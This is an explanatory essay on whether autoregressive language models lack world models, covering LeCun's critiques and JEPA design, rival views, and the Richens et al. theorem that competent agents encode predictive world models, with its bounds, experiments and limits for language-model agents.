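# Do autoregressive language models lack world models? The critiques, and what competence theorems say to them

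## What do the critics say language models lack?

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. After "The glass rolled off the table and", a well-trained network gives high probability to "fell" and almost none to "sang". Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of human writing. They then adjust it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

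Current models rarely answer without first writing a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes drop it for another. They write the trace using the same loop as before, so each token becomes input to everything after it. When such a model works as an agent, some of its tokens are commands, which ordinary software runs before pasting the results back into the text.

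Several prominent researchers hold that no autoregressive language model has a genuine model of the world. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. He spent twelve years at Meta, first as founding director of its AI research laboratory and then as chief AI scientist, and confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving. He is executive chairman of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025). By March 2026 the Paris company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language." LeCun held these views for years before he started the company, but he now has a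 large commercial stake in them.

### Three things called a world model

Much of the disagreement arises because "world model" has several meanings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and even policies. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given its goal and what has happened so far. Three senses matter for the argument about language models, and a chess example can show how they differ.

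A state representation is an internal encoding of the current situation, such as where each piece stands on a chessboard. A predictive world model approximates the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action taken. In chess, it predicts the board after a given move. In the most demanding sense, a world model is a separate module that the rest of the system consults to search, as a chess program tries out thousands of moves on an internal board before making one. A photograph of the board represents the state but doesn't predict the next one, and a player who knows every rule but moves on impulse can predict the result of a move but doesn't search.

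LeCun wants a world model to be a searchable module. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. It must predict in an "abstract representation space", which leaves out details that do not matter. He lists world simulators, digital twins and video generation systems among the things world models should not be.

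Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt require much less of a world model than LeCun does. In 2025 they proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive world model encoded in its behaviour. They count any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a bound, wherever it sits in the system and whether or not anything searches with it. LeCun's critique and the theorem could therefore both be true of the same machine. Both definitions include a predictor of the next state, so the plain term "world model" is best kept for that predictor.

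It also helps to separate four claims about a system: that it is competent, that it has a world model, that it uses the model to plan, and that the model is about the world. Planning here means predicting where candidate actions would lead and comparing the outcomes. A system cannot plan with a model it lacks, but inferring a later claim on this list from an earlier one requires an argument, and much of the debate consists of people making such inferences without one.

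### How LeCun's proposed agent would decide

The alternative dates from before ChatGPT. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an agent with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts future states.
- The cost module reduces any state, actual or predicted, to a single number, which is high when things are bad. Part of it is hard-wired and immune to training. The other part, the critic, learns to forecast the hard-wired cost.
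- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass from a table to a dishwasher. Perception turns the camera image x into a state representation, s[0] = Enc(x). The actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts each state from the one before it and the action taken, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores, F = Σ C(s[t]). If the model predicts that the glass will land on the floor, F is high, and the actor revises the sequence. All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate which small changes to its actions would lower F. Once the actor has found a sequence with a low F, the robot carries out only the first action or the first few, looks again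 and repeats the procedure. Memory stores the states and costs, from which the critic later learns. Control engineers have long used a similar procedure called model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns its world model and much of its cost function from data.

For longer tasks he wants a stack of such models. His usual example is a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level plans in coarse steps, such as getting to the airport and boarding a flight. Each step becomes a goal for the level below. To get to the airport, for example, that level works out how to leave the building and find a taxi.

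LeCun calls this deliberate route Mode-2. In Mode-1, a policy maps the state straight to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model to choose it. He considers language-model agents reactive in this sense. The Brown slides describe them as mapping state to action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". But the 2022 paper also explains how an agent could plan in Mode-2 and then train its policy to produce the planned action directly. Such an agent would behave much like a planner without searching when it acts. So even on LeCun's account, one cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether a system is planning.

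The proposed world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can represent its uncertainty about the next word by giving a score to every word in its finite vocabulary, but the possibilities for the next second of video can't be listed this way. A JEPA avoids this problem by encoding the present and the future as abstract representations and predicting the future's representation from the present's. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate what other cars will do but can ignore the individual leaves on the trees by the road. During training, the encoders can learn to produce the same output for every input, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. To prevent this, training also rewards representations that keep as much information about their inputs as possible.

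LeCun's 2022 proposal was a sketch, and he acknowledged its gaps. The configurator is supposed to break a complex task into sub-goals, but he did not specify how, and he called it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. He also left open how the actor should search when actions are discrete and gradients are of little help.

### The four critiques as testable claims

Most objections to language models are versions of four claims, each of which implies a prediction that could turn out false.

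1. *Compounding errors.* Every token carries some chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the procedure has no means of bringing it back. The share of fully correct answers should therefore fall exponentially as answers get longer.
2. *No planning.* A language model goes straight from the text so far to the next token, and nothing in it predicts where the available actions would lead. It should therefore fail at tasks that require comparing the outcomes of actions before taking any of them.
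3. *No grounding.* Much of what people know about the physical world comes from living in it and appears in no text, so a system trained on text has nothing to connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Its common sense should be shallow, and should come apart from reality wherever writers left the obvious unsaid.
4. *Physical and spatial failure.* A language model lacks the grasp of objects, space and motion that a house cat has. It should therefore go on failing at simple physical and spatial tasks even as it passes harder and harder written exams.

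These are different claims. The argument from compounding errors is that language models lack competence, at least over long stretches of text. The planning critique could be true even of a system with an excellent world model, if the system never used it. The grounding critique is that any model the system has is not about the world. Critics also observe failures at physical tasks, which directly show a lack of competence in one domain, and infer that the world model is missing. That inference is weaker than it looks, since a robot with a good world model could still drop a glass if its hand were poorly built.

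The first critique, from LeCun, also applies to his own planner. Errors can build up there too, because the planner feeds each predicted state back in as the input for the next prediction. The Brown slides describe the world model as "applied auto-regressively in representation space". His design has two defences against this. It observes the world again after every action or two, and it makes long-range predictions at the coarser levels of the stack. An agent that reads the results of its commands before continuing has something like the first defence, even if it runs on a language model.

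### How the emphasis has moved

LeCun has not always relied on the same critique. His 2022 paper gave two reasons why scaling up language models would not be enough. The first was that tokens suit text but are a poor fit for continuous signals such as video. The second was that language models were capable only of "very limited forms of reasoning", so limited that giving a model a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible".

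LeCun (2024) devoted a slide to compounding errors in a March lecture at Harvard. He claimed that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He gave (1−e)^n as the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct, where e is the chance of a fatal error at each token. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he showed the formula again at New York University on 10 September 2025. This time the slide stated the assumption that errors are independent.

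LeCun's Brown slides of April 2026 omit the formula, and his case now rests on high-dimensional continuous data, on robots, and on how quickly a system learns a new task. He opens the slides by asking why AI can "write code, pass the bar exam and win IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) but cannot clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no prior training, and he argues that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model has from text. In July 2026 he was still telling an audience in Paris that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul on 12 October he granted that next-word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, which involve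 predictable sequences, but said that most information in the real world is far less predictable (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆*).

This is a large concession, because an olympiad proof is long and a single false step can ruin it. Anyone who grants that language models win olympiads has given up the claim that their long outputs must fail. The 2022 remark about very limited reasoning also looks less accurate now. LeCun's criticism of how language models plan has changed the least of his original charges, and he still says that language-model agents react without looking ahead.

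More recently, critics have emphasized how quickly humans learn. A teenager learns to drive in far fewer hours than a machine needs. This comparison may well count against language models as a route to human-like intelligence, but it does little to show that they lack a world model, because a system that learns slowly could still end up with an accurate one.

### Other critics, other remedies

Other critics share LeCun's doubts about language models but mostly disagree with him about what is missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than a decade that statistical predictors mimic the patterns of language without grasping causality or logic. According to The Decoder, he wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. He argued on the American public-radio programme Marketplace (2025) that people should program some of the rules of the world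 into the algorithms. LeCun wants the system to learn nearly all of these rules. In the 2022 paper, he treats reasoning as a search for actions that minimise a cost function, with no built-in mechanism for handling symbols, though he leaves open whether this covers every form of human reasoning.

Joshua Tenenbaum, another cognitive scientist, is closer to Marcus. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) calls language a singular tool for thinking but argues that intelligence involves far more, citing young children as evidence. He favours probabilistic programs and Bayesian models, which represent possible causes explicitly and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in.

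Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs continual updating. This counts against any world model that stops learning when training ends, including one with the architecture LeCun prefers. Sutton and LeCun also disagree about method. In the Brown slides, LeCun advises colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, and to return to reinforcement learning only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome.

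Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University is also building world models, as is Google for its robots, and Marketplace describes their approaches as slightly different from LeCun's. These critics do not all agree on why language models fail, and the remedy depends on the reason. More video will not help if the models fail because they lack rules, nor will adding rules help if the problem is that they stop learning.

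### The case that the gap is one of degree

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a public debate with LeCun, which The Decoder summarised. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at sufficient scale produced complex organisms. He argued that current models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that studies of their internal circuits suggest they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed, and he saw no sign of saturation. LeCun replied that the future of the physical world is "basically an infinite list of possibilities", and that no system can assign probabilities to them as it does to words. Brown's examples are good evidence of competence and some evidence of internal structure. But they come from mathematics, where LeCun has since conceded the point, and they do little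 to settle the dispute about continuous data.

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026), an opinion paper from June, gives a more formal reply. It defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a starting distribution. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the only action is to append a token, and the transition function returns the text with that token added. Under this definition, language models are a tightly constrained special case of world models that handle only discrete tokens, move one token at a time, and recompute the state from the text at each pass.

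This argument is mathematically correct but shows very little. The transition function only adds a token to the end of the text, and Dubois himself calls it trivial and locates all the content in the policy. Defining the world as text does not address LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict what happens to a glass. The paper's better evidence comes from studies that found encodings of board positions and geography inside networks trained only on sequences of tokens. Dubois concludes that LeCun has confused the interface, which is made of tokens, with what the network represents internally. That is a fair objection to the slogan that language models predict tokens and not states. But the studies he cites mainly found representations of states. Showing that the networks also predict how states change would take a further argument, and showing that they can use those predictions to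 plan would take another.

Dubois also describes a spectrum of training methods between the two camps. It starts with ordinary language models, followed by networks that predict several tokens at once, networks that predict a summary of the text to come, and networks that predict their own next internal state. All of these can still learn from internet text. JEPA is at the far end, and training it requires records of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. He estimates that there are about a billion such samples, compared with about ten trillion tokens of text. He thinks reasoning traces already lengthen a language model's planning horizon, but he concedes to LeCun that closed-loop planning with an action-conditioned model in an abstract space is beyond current language models.

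There is some mathematical support for the idea of a spectrum, though it also partly supports the critics. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on similar representations of the world. It shows that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA in which the pair to be matched is the opening of a document and its continuation. The paper argues that this is a bad pair because both halves share the writer's wording and style. The network should therefore spend part of its capacity on style, and its representations should match those of vision systems less well than the representations of a JEPA with better pairs would. The paper presents this last step as a heuristic argument, not a proof.

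A simpler reply to LeCun seems to me stronger than either of these, and it is in Zhu.

Training text often describes actions and then their consequences. After a description of an action, predicting the next words means predicting the action's result, as a transition function does. After a description of a situation and a goal, it means choosing an action, as a policy does. One training objective can therefore teach both, without a separate module for either. The network learns to predict outcomes as people write about them, and its accuracy depends on how much of the world they have written down.

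## What does the theorem that competent agents contain world models prove?

Training on text could teach a network to predict the results of actions, but this possibility does not show that any network has learned to. One way to check is to look for the predictions inside the network. The competence theorem does not require looking inside, because it derives a predictive world model from an agent's success at reaching goals.

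Richens, Abel and colleagues presented the theorem in *General agents need world models* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They asked whether model-free agents, a type studied in reinforcement learning, offer a shortcut to human-level AI. A model-free agent learns which actions tend to work, whereas a model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to choose. The model-free approach is attractive because an accurate model of a messy real environment can be prohibitively hard to learn, and some model-free robot controllers, such as RT-2 and π0, are already very capable.

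### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem concerns an idealised environment called a controlled Markov process, with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

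Suppose a robot is in the hall of a flat with a sticky kitchen door. When it pushes the door, it gets through to the kitchen three times in ten and otherwise stays in the hall. The transition function gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For pushing the door from the hall and reaching the kitchen, P = 0.3.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and a time, which can be now, next or eventually (with no deadline). Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, which the agent must achieve in order, and sequences can be joined by "or", which lets the agent choose between them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. That goal consists of two sequences of three simple goals each, joined by "or". Its depth is 3, the length of the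 longest sequence.

The agent is a policy that never chooses at random. Two numbers define its competence, the goal depth n and the failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, from every starting state, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1−δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.45 if the best possible chance is 0.5, and at least 0.0009 if the best possible chance is 0.001.

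Because the standard is relative, bad luck doesn't count against the agent. But the standard allows no exceptions, so if there is even one goal that some policy could reach and the agent has no chance of reaching, the agent's failure rate is 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose an agent meets this standard. The theorem states that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

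|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If δ = 0.1 and a transition happens half the time (P = 0.5), then at depth 11 the fraction under the root is 0.5/(10 × 0.9), or about 0.056, and the largest possible error is about 0.24. The estimate could lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, a range too wide to be much use as a model. At depth 101 the largest error falls to about 0.07. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of depth, so ten times the depth cuts it only by a factor of about three.

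| Goal depth | Largest error, P = 0.5 | Largest error, P = 0.1 | Largest error, P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The errors in the right-hand column are the smallest in absolute terms but the largest relative to P. At depth 101, the estimate of a one-in-a-hundred transition could be off by 0.015, which is more than P itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent's policy distinguishes a rare event from an impossible one. The largest error drops below P only when the depth exceeds 221, and reducing it to a tenth of P requires goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. This gap matters because rare transitions are often the important ones, as when a robot waiter drops one glass in a hundred.

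When a transition has no randomness, so that P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero for every δ below 1. In a fully deterministic environment, an agent with any chance of success at every achievable goal therefore has a policy that determines all the rules exactly. This is because such an agent never picks an impossible option when a possible one is available, whatever the goal, so its choices separate the possible from the impossible everywhere.

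### How an agent's choices reveal the probabilities

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues add the third case. Their proof is a procedure for deriving a world model from a policy and its goals.

Give the robot in the hall a composite goal with two options:

- Turn left first. Then push the door ten times in all and get through at most r times.
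- Turn right first. Then push the door ten times in all and get through more than r times.

The robot returns to the hall after each push and has no time limit. Both options involve the same ten pushes, and the robot cannot influence how many succeed. Its first turn is therefore a bet on whether the number of successes will exceed r.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution. With P = 0.3, the chance of at most 2 successes in ten is 0.38, and the chance of at most 3 is 0.65. An optimal robot therefore turns right when r is 2, betting on more than 2 successes (a chance of 0.62), and turns left when r is 3, betting on at most 3. An observer who raises r one step at a time sees the robot switch from right to left at r = 3, which is the median number of successes. The median of a binomial distribution is always within one of its mean, here 10P, so the observer can estimate P as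 3/10.

The estimate is exactly right by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any P between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes give more possible switching points, and each corresponds to a narrower range of P.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. It can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least (1−δ) times the better one's. At r = 2 the chances are 0.38 and 0.62. With δ = 0.1, the worse bet would need a chance of at least 0.56, so the robot still has to turn right. With δ = 0.4, the worse bet needs only 0.37, so the robot may turn left. If it does, the observer will estimate P as 0.2.

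To get a general bound, let k be the switching point. The chances of at most k successes and of at least k successes must both be (1−δ)/(2−δ) or more. That threshold is 0.5 for a perfect agent and about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then limits how far k can lie from the mean, and dividing that limit by the number of trials gives a bound on the error in P.

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, with one sub-goal for the opening turn and two for each push (pushing the door from the hall, then ending up in the right place). In general, m trials require a depth of 2m+1. In terms of trials, the error bound is √(P(1−P)/m) divided by √(1−δ). The numerator is the standard error of a proportion estimated from m observations, so a reliable agent's choices about m trials let us estimate P about as precisely as watching the transition m times would. When the failure rate δ is very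 small and the goal depth n is large, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper result, in which the error scales as δ/√n plus 1/n.

Recovering the whole transition function means repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. With fifty trials, the observer can find each switching point by repeated halving in about six questions, which makes about 12,000 either-or answers in total. The proof uses no other goals, so it needs competence at only a small fraction of the goals the theorem covers.

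These goals are also unusual in that they depend on the world only through one transition probability, as Cifuentes (2026) observes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. With no deadline, an agent can wander at random between trials without penalty, as long as it calculates its opening choice correctly. The proof therefore infers a world model from the agent's good bets about how often things happen, and relies almost not at all on its skill at navigation.

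### Why the goals must be long and varied

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows why the first needs goals with several steps. They define a myopic agent as one that pursues only goals about the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal at all of these goals, its policy is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

Suppose a lamp comes on 90% of the time when an agent presses a red switch and 10% of the time when it presses a blue one. An agent that wants the lamp on in the next state presses red. It would do the same if the chances were 51% and 50%, or 2% and 1%. Its choice shows which switch is more likely to turn on the lamp, but not how likely either switch is to do so.

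The proof places any myopic policy in an environment where all actions have identical effects. No choice can be wrong there, so the policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. But a longer goal such as "more than three times in ten" requires the agent to compare P with a fixed standard, not only with the effect of another action.

Myopia in this sense is a limit on which goals an agent can reach. Every agent in the theorem, myopic or not, produces its output one step at a time, so the second theorem does not show that emitting one token at a time means a network lacks a world model.

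Long goals are not sufficient either, because an agent can look far ahead in the service of a single aim, and an expert at one task, even a long one, may need only a fragment of a world model. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. It assumes that the observer starts out treating all possible environments as equally likely and that the policy depends only on the present state. In almost every environment, exactly one action is best in each state, so the policy reveals one choice per state. The information in bits is therefore the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. Specifying the transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits,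 because they are real numbers.

The theorem does not apply to a chess program that only tries to win, because that program has a single goal. To qualify, it would have to be good at reaching nearly any specified sequence of positions. A single game is also the wrong kind of environment, since the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other and captured pieces do not come back. These limits count against a comparison in the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, which states that there is "no capability without understanding" and likens the agent to a human who must learn a mental model of the board, the moves and the opponent to play chess.

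### The experiment

Real agents are unlikely to meet a standard that allows no exceptions, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents fall short of it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which an action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then queried the agents using a simpler version of the procedure, which has a weaker guarantee.

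At every level of training and every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. Their failure rate in the theorem's sense was therefore 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. For each level of training, Richens and colleagues also found the greatest goal depth at which an agent fell short of the best possible chance of success by no more than 4% on average. As that depth n grew, the average error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2), the same rate as in the theorem's worst-case bound.

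Asking the same agents deeper questions helped only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and then only to 0.031 at depth 600. The improvement probably slowed because the questions had already recovered the agents' own estimates of the probabilities, including their mistakes.

An important limitation of the experiment is that its agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used those estimates to choose their actions, so they already contained an explicit model for the procedure to recover from their choices alone. The results are good evidence that the procedure works even on agents with serious gaps in their competence, but no evidence that a world model emerges in agents whose designers did not give them one. The argument for that claim depends on the proof,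 which makes no assumption about how the agent works inside.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

The world model in the theorem is a set of numbers that anyone can compute from the agent's policy. The agent doesn't have to store them anywhere as numbers.

The theorem uses one fixed procedure to extract a model from an agent. The procedure works without training or adjustment for every agent and environment that satisfy the assumptions, so the probabilities it recovers must come from the agent. This largely avoids a worry that also arises about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read facts from a network's activations: a sufficiently clever decoder can read a model into almost anything by supplying whatever the system lacks. The questioner does still supply the vocabulary for the theorem's procedure. To ask about the hall, the push and the kitchen, one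 must already know that these are the relevant states and actions.

The theorem does not prove that a competent agent plans. A system could look up its actions in a table that lists a good action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem, and its policy would contain a world model, even though the system never predicted anything or compared outcomes. Such a table would be far too large to build for any interesting environment, but the proof still counts it as a policy.

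Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. This position is more cautious than the lay summary's remark about understanding, and it is the one the proof supports.

A neural network computes its policy from its activations, so any information in the policy must also be in the activations in some form, though that form could be very unlike a simulator. The LessWrong explainer similarly describes its own result as "a long way from demonstrating" that the information inside an agent has the structure of a world model.

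The theorem shows that the recovered model is accurate, because competence here means success in the actual environment. Older representation theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, show only that a sufficiently consistent agent behaves as if it held certain beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues also give a variant of this kind, in which an agent's choices are near-optimal according to its own model, and the same procedure recovers that model whether or not it is accurate.

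The theorem does not show that every agent with a world model is competent. If an agent has an excellent world model but plans badly, the procedure might recover very little of that model. Critics therefore cannot use the theorem to infer from a failed task that an agent lacks a world model.

The original proof covers only agents that never randomise, in environments they fully observe. Cifuentes extends it to random policies and partial observation. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, certify one transition at a time, so their result does not require competence at every goal.

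### How it differs from earlier theorems

The claim that control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that their result changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". In their set-up, a system produces events, a regulator responds to them, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. For example, a heating system responds to the weather, and the two together determine a room's temperature. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. Their theorem is that in the simplest optimal regulator, the response is a function of the event.

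The proof is short. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in different ways that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest such regulator always gives the same response to a given event.

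Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only that function from events to responses. A thermostat that turns the heating on in cold weather and off in mild weather has such a model, though it predicts nothing. Richens and colleagues point out that the function could even be constant, with the regulator doing the same thing whatever happens. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a room that is always freezing has a perfectly predictable temperature. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen".

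A modern version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), comes closer to proving the claim in the original paper's title. It proves that any good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. But it shows only that this interpretation is possible, and another with a simpler model might suit the same agent better. The competence theorem does not allow a similar choice of interpretation, because a fixed procedure produces numbers that must match the real transition probabilities to within the bound.

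The most closely related theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that keep a single task while their environment changes. Suppose an agent diagnoses a disease from a fever. If a new drug suppresses fevers, the disease remains as common as before, but a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence that a patient doesn't have it. If an outbreak makes the disease more common, fevers become more common too. An agent that adjusts its diagnoses correctly to both changes must in effect have encoded that the disease causes the fever and not the reverse.

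Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions across a large set of such changes determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success. Decisions slightly worse than optimal determine an approximation, which may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

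However, their theorem excludes a large class of tasks, those in which the agent's decisions alter the environment. It covers a diagnosis, which does not change whether the patient is ill, but not a robot's push, which changes where the robot is. The competence theorem does cover actions like the robot's, in a fixed environment with changing goals, but it guarantees less knowledge of causes. A transition function can give the chance that a patient will have both the disease and a fever tomorrow without settling which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a familiar one.

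### Why it is not a simple rebuttal of LeCun

Richens and colleagues say their theorem motivates explicitly model-based designs, and they cite LeCun's 2022 proposal as one of them. Their conference slides include the heading "No model-free path to AGI" and the advice that "we should focus on learning good world models." This differs from using the theorem against LeCun by arguing that language models are competent and must therefore contain world models. They reason that model-free training loses its main attraction if a general agent has to learn the dynamics of its environment anyway. An explicitly model-based design can address that learning problem directly, and it may also need less data and be easier to interpret.

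The theorem supports the first step of this reasoning better than the second. It implies that model-free training cannot avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works, but it gives no reason to think that a separate module will learn this more accurately than a large network trained for some other purpose. The proof treats both kinds of agent alike, so which one learns more accurately is an empirical question.

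Richens and colleagues also see a limit on what any agent can do, because training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the relevant parts of the world. Where learning such a model isn't feasible, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks, and the agent will have to do some of its learning while it works. Sutton, who insists that every approximation of the world needs continual updating, would presumably agree.

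LeCun could accept the proof. The theorem implies that if language models lack an adequate world model, they must fail badly at some multi-step goals, and he thinks they do. His opponents can use the same theorem to argue that because language models are competent, they must have a world model. Both arguments are valid, so choosing between them depends on whether language models are competent in the theorem's demanding sense, which no proof about idealised agents can establish.

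## Do language models meet the theorem's conditions?

Papers on language-model agents already cite the competence theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments these agents work in, cites it as proof that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents". It also cites the theorem for the claim that an agent that can predict an action's result should do no worse than one that can't, but this is the converse of what the theorem proves. The theorem also applies to language-model agents only if they meet its conditions.

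### What the states and actions are

One option is to treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, as Dubois does. The theorem doesn't apply to this environment, because text only grows and the agent can never return to an earlier state. Changing the setup so that the theorem applied would achieve little, because the transition function would still be trivial.

It is more useful to treat a whole command as one action, as *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) does. The policy is then everything that produces the command, including the network, the program that samples the tokens and the reasoning trace. If the policy contains a world model, part of that model may be in the prompt. An agent could meet the theorem's standard by reading a machine's manual in its context.

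A sandboxed computer fits the theorem's environment fairly well. It has finitely many states, its rules stay the same, and an agent that can restore a snapshot can return to an earlier state. The fit is worse outside the sandbox, where some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and websites can change from one day to the next.

The theorem also assumes a single fixed environment, whereas a language model may start each task in an unfamiliar codebase or company. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that must work out which environment they are in. Suppose two flats have identical halls, but the kitchen door opens with a push in one and a pull in the other. The paper proves that an agent close enough to optimal in both must have different memories when it reaches the two halls. But the memory might hold only a label for the flat, and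 not the probability that a push will work.

A second theorem in the same paper does recover the local dynamics from memory. It assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate how well every action would serve a set of probe goals. Because the goals are chosen so that these estimates are themselves predictions about the next state, the assumption is already close to the conclusion.

### Where the goal enters

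The theorem requires an agent that accepts any goal in a large family, and language models fit this condition best. A developer can type a new goal, such as "get through the door more than three times in ten", into a prompt without retraining the model.

However, things in the prompt other than the goal can also influence what the model does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on grids where it had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

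The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time with the useless key present, so the key did little harm by the theorem's standard, which is based only on success. In another layout, which had two equally short paths, putting a key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%.

### Agents that cannot see everything

The original theorem requires an agent that always sees the full state, but most language-model agents see only what their commands return. Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole grid, partly because they had found that language models, including frontier ones, did poorly when part of it was hidden. For example, the models retraced their steps for no reason.

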